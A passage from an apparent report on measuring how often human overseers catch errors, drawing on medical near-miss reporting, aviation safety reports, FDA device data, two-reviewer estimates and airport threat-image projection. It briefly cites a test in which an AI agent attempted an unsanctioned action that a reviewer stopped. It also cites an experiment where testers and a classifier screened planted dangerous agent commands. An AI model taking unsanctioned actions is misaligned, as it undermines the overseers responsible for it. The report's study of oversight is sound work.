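| Overseers catch more | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 10% | 80 |
| Overseers report more | 1,000 | 400 | 600 | 20% | 80 |

The number of missed errors doubles in the first case, falls by two-thirds in the second and stays the same in the third. In a hospital, the count also rises with the number of patients. *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care* (2026) warns that workload, fear and a poor reporting culture suppress reports of near misses more than reports of harm.

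The share of near misses that people report can be low. *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting*, published in 2026, describes a survey of 2,200 operating room nurses in China. Of the 1,551 who had seen a near miss in the past year, such as a miscounted sponge or a mislabelled sample, only 478 (31%) had formally reported one. The nurses gave their counts as ranges, and the midpoints of those ranges add up to about 6,500 near misses seen and about 1,300 reported, or one in five. Several nurses may have seen the same event, so the share of events that somebody reported could be higher.

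Errors that people fix quickly seem especially likely to go unreported. A nurse in the interview study *Fix and forget or fix and report* described colleagues who pick up the wrong intravenous fluid, notice, and put it back. If they reported every case, the nurse said, they would "drown in paperwork". Another interviewee said nurses don't consider an error a near miss if they had a chance to fix it. A doctor who corrects a dose in an AI-drafted note is just as unlikely to report it, though the software may save the edit.

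In many near misses, nobody catches the error. A doctor who deletes an invented allergy from a draft note has caught an error, but one who signs the note has missed it, even if the patient escapes harm by never happening to need that drug. According to *Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care*, the World Health Organization's classification does not separate incidents that someone stopped in time from those that carried no risk of harm. Some other schemes record whether an intervention prevented the harm.

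Leaving out errors that nobody caught but that happened to do no harm can greatly inflate the interception rate. Suppose overseers catch 40 of 100 errors, another 55 do no harm by luck, and 5 hurt someone. An organisation that records only catches and injuries would calculate a rate of 40 out of 45, or 89%, when the true rate is 40%.

### Heinrich's ratio

If near misses and accidents always occurred in the same proportion, a safety manager could estimate one from the other. In 1931, Herbert Heinrich, an American writer on industrial safety, estimated that of every 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. Safety managers often draw this ratio as a triangle and conclude that preventing small accidents will prevent a proportional number of serious ones.

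Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, calls this conclusion a myth. Neither Manuele nor the co-author of a later edition of Heinrich's book could find the original data, so nobody can check them. The first edition applied the ratio to accidents with the same cause, the second to accidents "of the same kind", and the third to those that also involved the same person. Heinrich did not explain the changes. In the fourth edition he wrote that the ratio came from more than 5,000 cases, which would have required files on about 4,500 accidents that hurt nobody, and companies rarely kept such files.

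The ratio also gives absurd results for some accidents. Manuele points out that it would give a worker who fell from the tenth floor a ten in eleven chance of escaping injury. The top of the triangle is a "major injury", which many people misread as a death. Heinrich used the term for any case reported to an insurer or a state compensation commissioner, and he wrote that most of these were not even fractures.

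Insurance records provide better evidence against the ratio, since serious injuries evidently declined less than minor ones. American workers' compensation claims became less frequent between 1999 and 2003, but claims under $2,000 fell about three times as much as those of $10,000 to $50,000, and about five times as much as those above $50,000.

Near misses may still give some warning of serious accidents. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, followed more than 25,000 American mines and similar sites from 2000 to 2012. Each additional reported event without an injury raised the odds of a death at the same mine the next year by 8%. But larger mines have more events of every kind, and after adjusting for hours worked and other injuries, the increase was only 2%. With the same adjustments, each additional permanently disabling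 injury raised the odds by 37%.

How Yorio and Moore grouped the injuries determined whether their results formed a triangle. Before they adjusted for mine size, injuries that caused no lost working time predicted deaths slightly better than injuries that did, contrary to Heinrich's theory. But when they grouped mines by total days lost, the risk of a death rose steadily with severity.

The mines also reported 22,140 events without an injury and almost 149,000 injuries, the reverse of Heinrich's pattern. This is probably because they had to report only certain types of harmless event, such as roof falls and fires. *Detecting Patient Safety Errors by Characterizing Incidents Reported by Medical Imaging Staff* found a similar reversal, with near misses making up 26.3% of reports and incidents 72.6%. Reported ratios therefore depend as much on reporting rules and habits as on danger.

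A fixed ratio of near misses to accidents would be especially implausible for errors that people are supposed to catch, because the ratio changes with the share they catch. If every uncaught error caused harm, overseers who caught 50% of errors would have one near miss for each accident, and overseers who caught 90% would have nine.

### Aviation's confidential reports

The best-known collection of near-miss reports is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Its contributors include pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, maintenance staff and drone crews, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Reporting is voluntary, and NASA removes names and other identifying details. NASA (2021) says the system aims to find out why something went wrong rather than who was responsible, and to detect "weak signals" of danger before an accident.

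The system receives about 100,000 reports a year, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* (Wiles, 2025). With that many, analysts can spot a procedure that has confused crews at several airports, even if each crew thought its mistake was a one-off, and alert the people who can fix the problem. A few detailed reports may be enough, because analysts can identify a hazard without knowing how common it is.

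The reports can't show how often crews make errors or catch them. The Federal Aviation Administration acknowledges that the reports cover only some incidents. Some people don't know about the system, and others don't consider an incident serious enough to report. Some may report mainly to reduce their culpability for breaking a rule. Descriptions can also be inaccurate. Even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's data.

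According to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'*, NASA expected more than 100,000 reports in 2023, 52% more than in 2020, and considered the increase a good sign. It may have been, but the pandemic had cut air travel in 2020, so much of the increase probably came from more people flying. The number of reports also depends on the law, which gives reporters some protection against fines and action against their licences. NASA says that removing this protection would cause "a significant loss of safety data".

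A similar system for AI would have to offer comparable protection, since a nurse or moderator who reports a near miss may have to admit approving a wrong output. Single reports can at least confirm that a person intercepted an error. In 2026, for example, a human reviewer stopped an unsanctioned action by an AI agent that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing, according to the institute's *Incident Report*.

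### Reports on medical devices that use AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of problems with medical devices in a public database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would likely cause either if they happened again. Doctors and patients can also report problems voluntarily.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 on devices that use AI. They described 857 malfunctions (91%), 84 injuries (9%) and two deaths, and according to the reports, the device caused neither death. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, but their makers may have been more diligent about reporting, so those devices weren't necessarily the most dangerous. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled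 Medical Devices* (2025) found a similar split in 489 reports, with 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death.

Many of these reports may have nothing to do with AI. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 on devices that the FDA lists as using AI. At least 115 of them, about 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming.

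One of the devices, the TruDi system, tells surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries in the about three years the system was on the market without AI, and it has received at least 100 since the manufacturer added AI in 2021. Two patients who had strokes have sued, alleging that the AI contributed. Integra LifeSciences, which owns TruDi, says there is no credible evidence of a causal link and that the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong. Without the number of operations in each period, outsiders can't tell whether the rate of problems rose.

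The FDA's database has no category for errors that somebody caught. Every report is classed as a malfunction, an injury or a death, so a wrong result that a doctor noticed in time would appear as a malfunction, if at all. Babic and colleagues point out that doctors may ignore a product they find unhelpful, in which case neither the bad output nor the doctor's good judgement is recorded. The database also doesn't track human error separately. One injury report concerned a heart scan that wrongly came back negative, but the company traced the mistake to a human analyst rather than the software.

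Reading the report descriptions can reveal a few interceptions. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) cites an analysis of 266 reports in which 16% described harm and 4% described near misses. Most of the rest described hazards that could have hurt someone in other circumstances. In the near misses, a user had stepped in, for instance to stop an insulin overdose. That makes about 43 cases of harm and 11 interceptions, so people stopped 11 of 54, or 20%. Like the 89% in the earlier example, this is not an interception rate, because a user who prevents an overdose has much less reason to contact the manufacturer than one whose patient was injured.

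People may also disagree about whether the AI made an error. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and found that the device had missed only one rhythm. Outsiders have little information to check such conclusions. In the sample studied by Babic and colleagues, every report lacked the event's location and 32% lacked its date. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases* (2026) adds that device databases have no specific codes for AI, so researchers have to screen many reports by hand.

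Hospitals could learn more by investigating cases themselves. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and Labkoff, 2026) proposes a formal review of AI errors and near misses, modelled on the meetings where doctors discuss cases that went badly. Reviewers would preserve the facts, work out how the tool and its user together caused the error, and assign someone to fix the problem. This could show why a doctor accepted a wrong output, but reviewers would still see only the errors somebody had noticed.

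### Estimating missed errors with two reviewers

One way to estimate the number of unnoticed errors is to have two people check the same outputs independently. Suppose reviewer A finds 30 errors, reviewer B finds 24, and 12 errors appear on both lists. A found 12 of B's 24 errors, which suggests that A finds about half of all errors. If A's 30 errors are half the total, there are 60:

estimated total = (A's errors × B's errors) / shared errors = 30 × 24 / 12 = 60

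| | B found it | B missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A found it | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| A missed it | 12 | 18 (estimated) | 30 |
| Total | 24 | 36 | 60 |

A found 30 of the 60 errors, or 50%, and B found 24, or 40%. Together they found 42, or 70%. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake, by marking the fish from one catch and counting how many turn up in the next.

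The estimate is rough because it is based on so few errors. The lists are consistent with a true total of anywhere from about 50 to 90, so A's rate could be between about 33% and 60%.

Shared blind spots are a bigger problem, because collecting more data doesn't remove them. Suppose the outputs contain another 40 errors that neither reviewer can recognise, such as omissions that leave no sign on the screen. The two lists would not change, so the formula would still give 60, but the true total would be 100. A's real catch rate would be 30%, B's 24%, and their combined rate 42% instead of 70%.

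Anthropic's experiment with planted commands tests the method, because the true total is known. Human testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, the company's classifier blocked 937, and 137 were on both lists. The formula gives 937 × 143 / 137, or about 978 commands, which is 7% too few. That estimate would put the testers' catch rate at 14.6% instead of 13.6%, and the classifier's at 96% instead of 89%. The testers and the classifier must have tended to miss the same commands, even though the testers were human and the classifier was a machine. Two doctors with the same training could easily have more misses in common, which would make the estimate even lower relative to the true total.

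The formula can also overstate the total number of errors. If one reviewer checks mainly drug doses and the other mainly patient histories, their lists will overlap less, which raises the estimate. False alarms have the same effect, because two people rarely make the same one. Someone therefore has to confirm that each listed error is real. The reviewers also mustn't see each other's work. A pharmacist who checks prescriptions after a doctor has corrected them can't serve as the second reviewer, because the errors the doctor caught are already gone.

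### Fake threats in airport baggage

Organisations that insert errors themselves don't have to estimate the total number of errors. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the basic idea to proposals for testing radar monitors, which the psychologist Donald Broadbent mentioned in 1964.

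Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe the system in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. Airports typically add fake threats to between 1% and 4% of bags. When a screener suspects a prohibited item, they press a button, and the software immediately shows whether it had added a fake. If it had, the screener must check the bag again without the fake. If not, staff search the bag. The software records each fake as found or missed, and the European Union requires extra training for screeners who find too few.

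Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their bags. Screeners who found more of the fakes also did better in the covert tests, so the fakes measured a real skill. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the fakes, so a screener who finds 90% of the fakes shouldn't be expected to find 90% of real threats.

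The 79% also depends on how hard the tests were. The odds of finding an item in the hardest covert tests were about an eighth of the odds in the easiest. If the airport had chosen harder tests, the same screeners would have scored lower.

Some of the gap between fakes and real items probably comes from fakes that are easy to recognise. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners judged about a third of the fakes unrealistic. Fakes can also become familiar. Over the four years, the average screener saw about 1,650 of them, drawn from two libraries of roughly 1,000 images each. The airport replaced at least a tenth of the images every year. Detection of the fakes rose during the study, but the researchers couldn't tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images.

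Planting threats also changes what screeners expect. This is partly deliberate, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. The fakes appeared in 2.9% of images, far more often than real bombs do, so screeners may be more alert than they would be without them. But screeners who only encounter fake threats may relax once the software shows that it hasn't added one, which is when they should suspect a real weapon. Buser and colleagues recommend continuing covert tests for this reason.

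Measuring one person's performance takes many fakes. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. As scores rose and screeners became harder to tell apart, the number needed increased to 189. A reliability of 0.9, which is more suitable for decisions about someone's job, required between 357 and 728. The system also didn't record false alarms properly, so the airport couldn't tell a skilled screener from one who pressed the button too readily.

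Planted threats can also show how performance changes during a shift. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, cites a study in which detection fell by 2% after ten minutes when workload was high, then declined faster as the shift continued. These results are useful only if someone collects them. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a report by US government auditors, charts the percentage of American airports that did not report their data for 2009 to 2014.

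### Planting errors in AI output

Anthropic applied this method to AI oversight by planting commands, but it did so in a test environment, where approving one did no damage. Planting errors in live work would give a more realistic measurement but would require more care.

The results could also help estimate how many real errors overseers miss. Suppose overseers catch 80 of 100 planted errors and also find 40 real ones in the same outputs. If they catch both kinds equally well, there were 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50 real errors, and they missed 10. If real errors are harder to spot and overseers catch only 60% of them, there were about 67, and they missed about 27. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones.

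Reusing the AI's own past mistakes would make the planted errors more realistic, but the known mistakes are those somebody noticed, so they are probably easier to catch than average. An organisation could add errors that were discovered only later, through a complaint or an injury. It could also include outputs that experts have confirmed as correct, to measure how often overseers wrongly override the AI.

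Measuring how often an individual doctor catches errors would take a while. A doctor who reviews 50 AI drafts a day, 2.9% of them with a planted error, would need almost 70 working days to see 100 planted errors. A hospital could get a rate for a whole department much sooner by pooling its doctors' results.

Removing planted errors is harder with AI than at an airport, where the fake weapon exists only on a screen. If a doctor signs a note with a planted allergy, the software has to restore the original before the note reaches the patient's record. The doctor may already have chosen a different drug because of the false allergy, which restoring the note wouldn't undo. The software would therefore have to alert the doctor immediately and hold any related orders until the doctor rechecked them. The doctor would also have to review the restored draft, because it could contain a real error. For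 a car on a public road, no comparable safeguard would be fast enough, so researchers have to plant driving errors in simulators or on test tracks.
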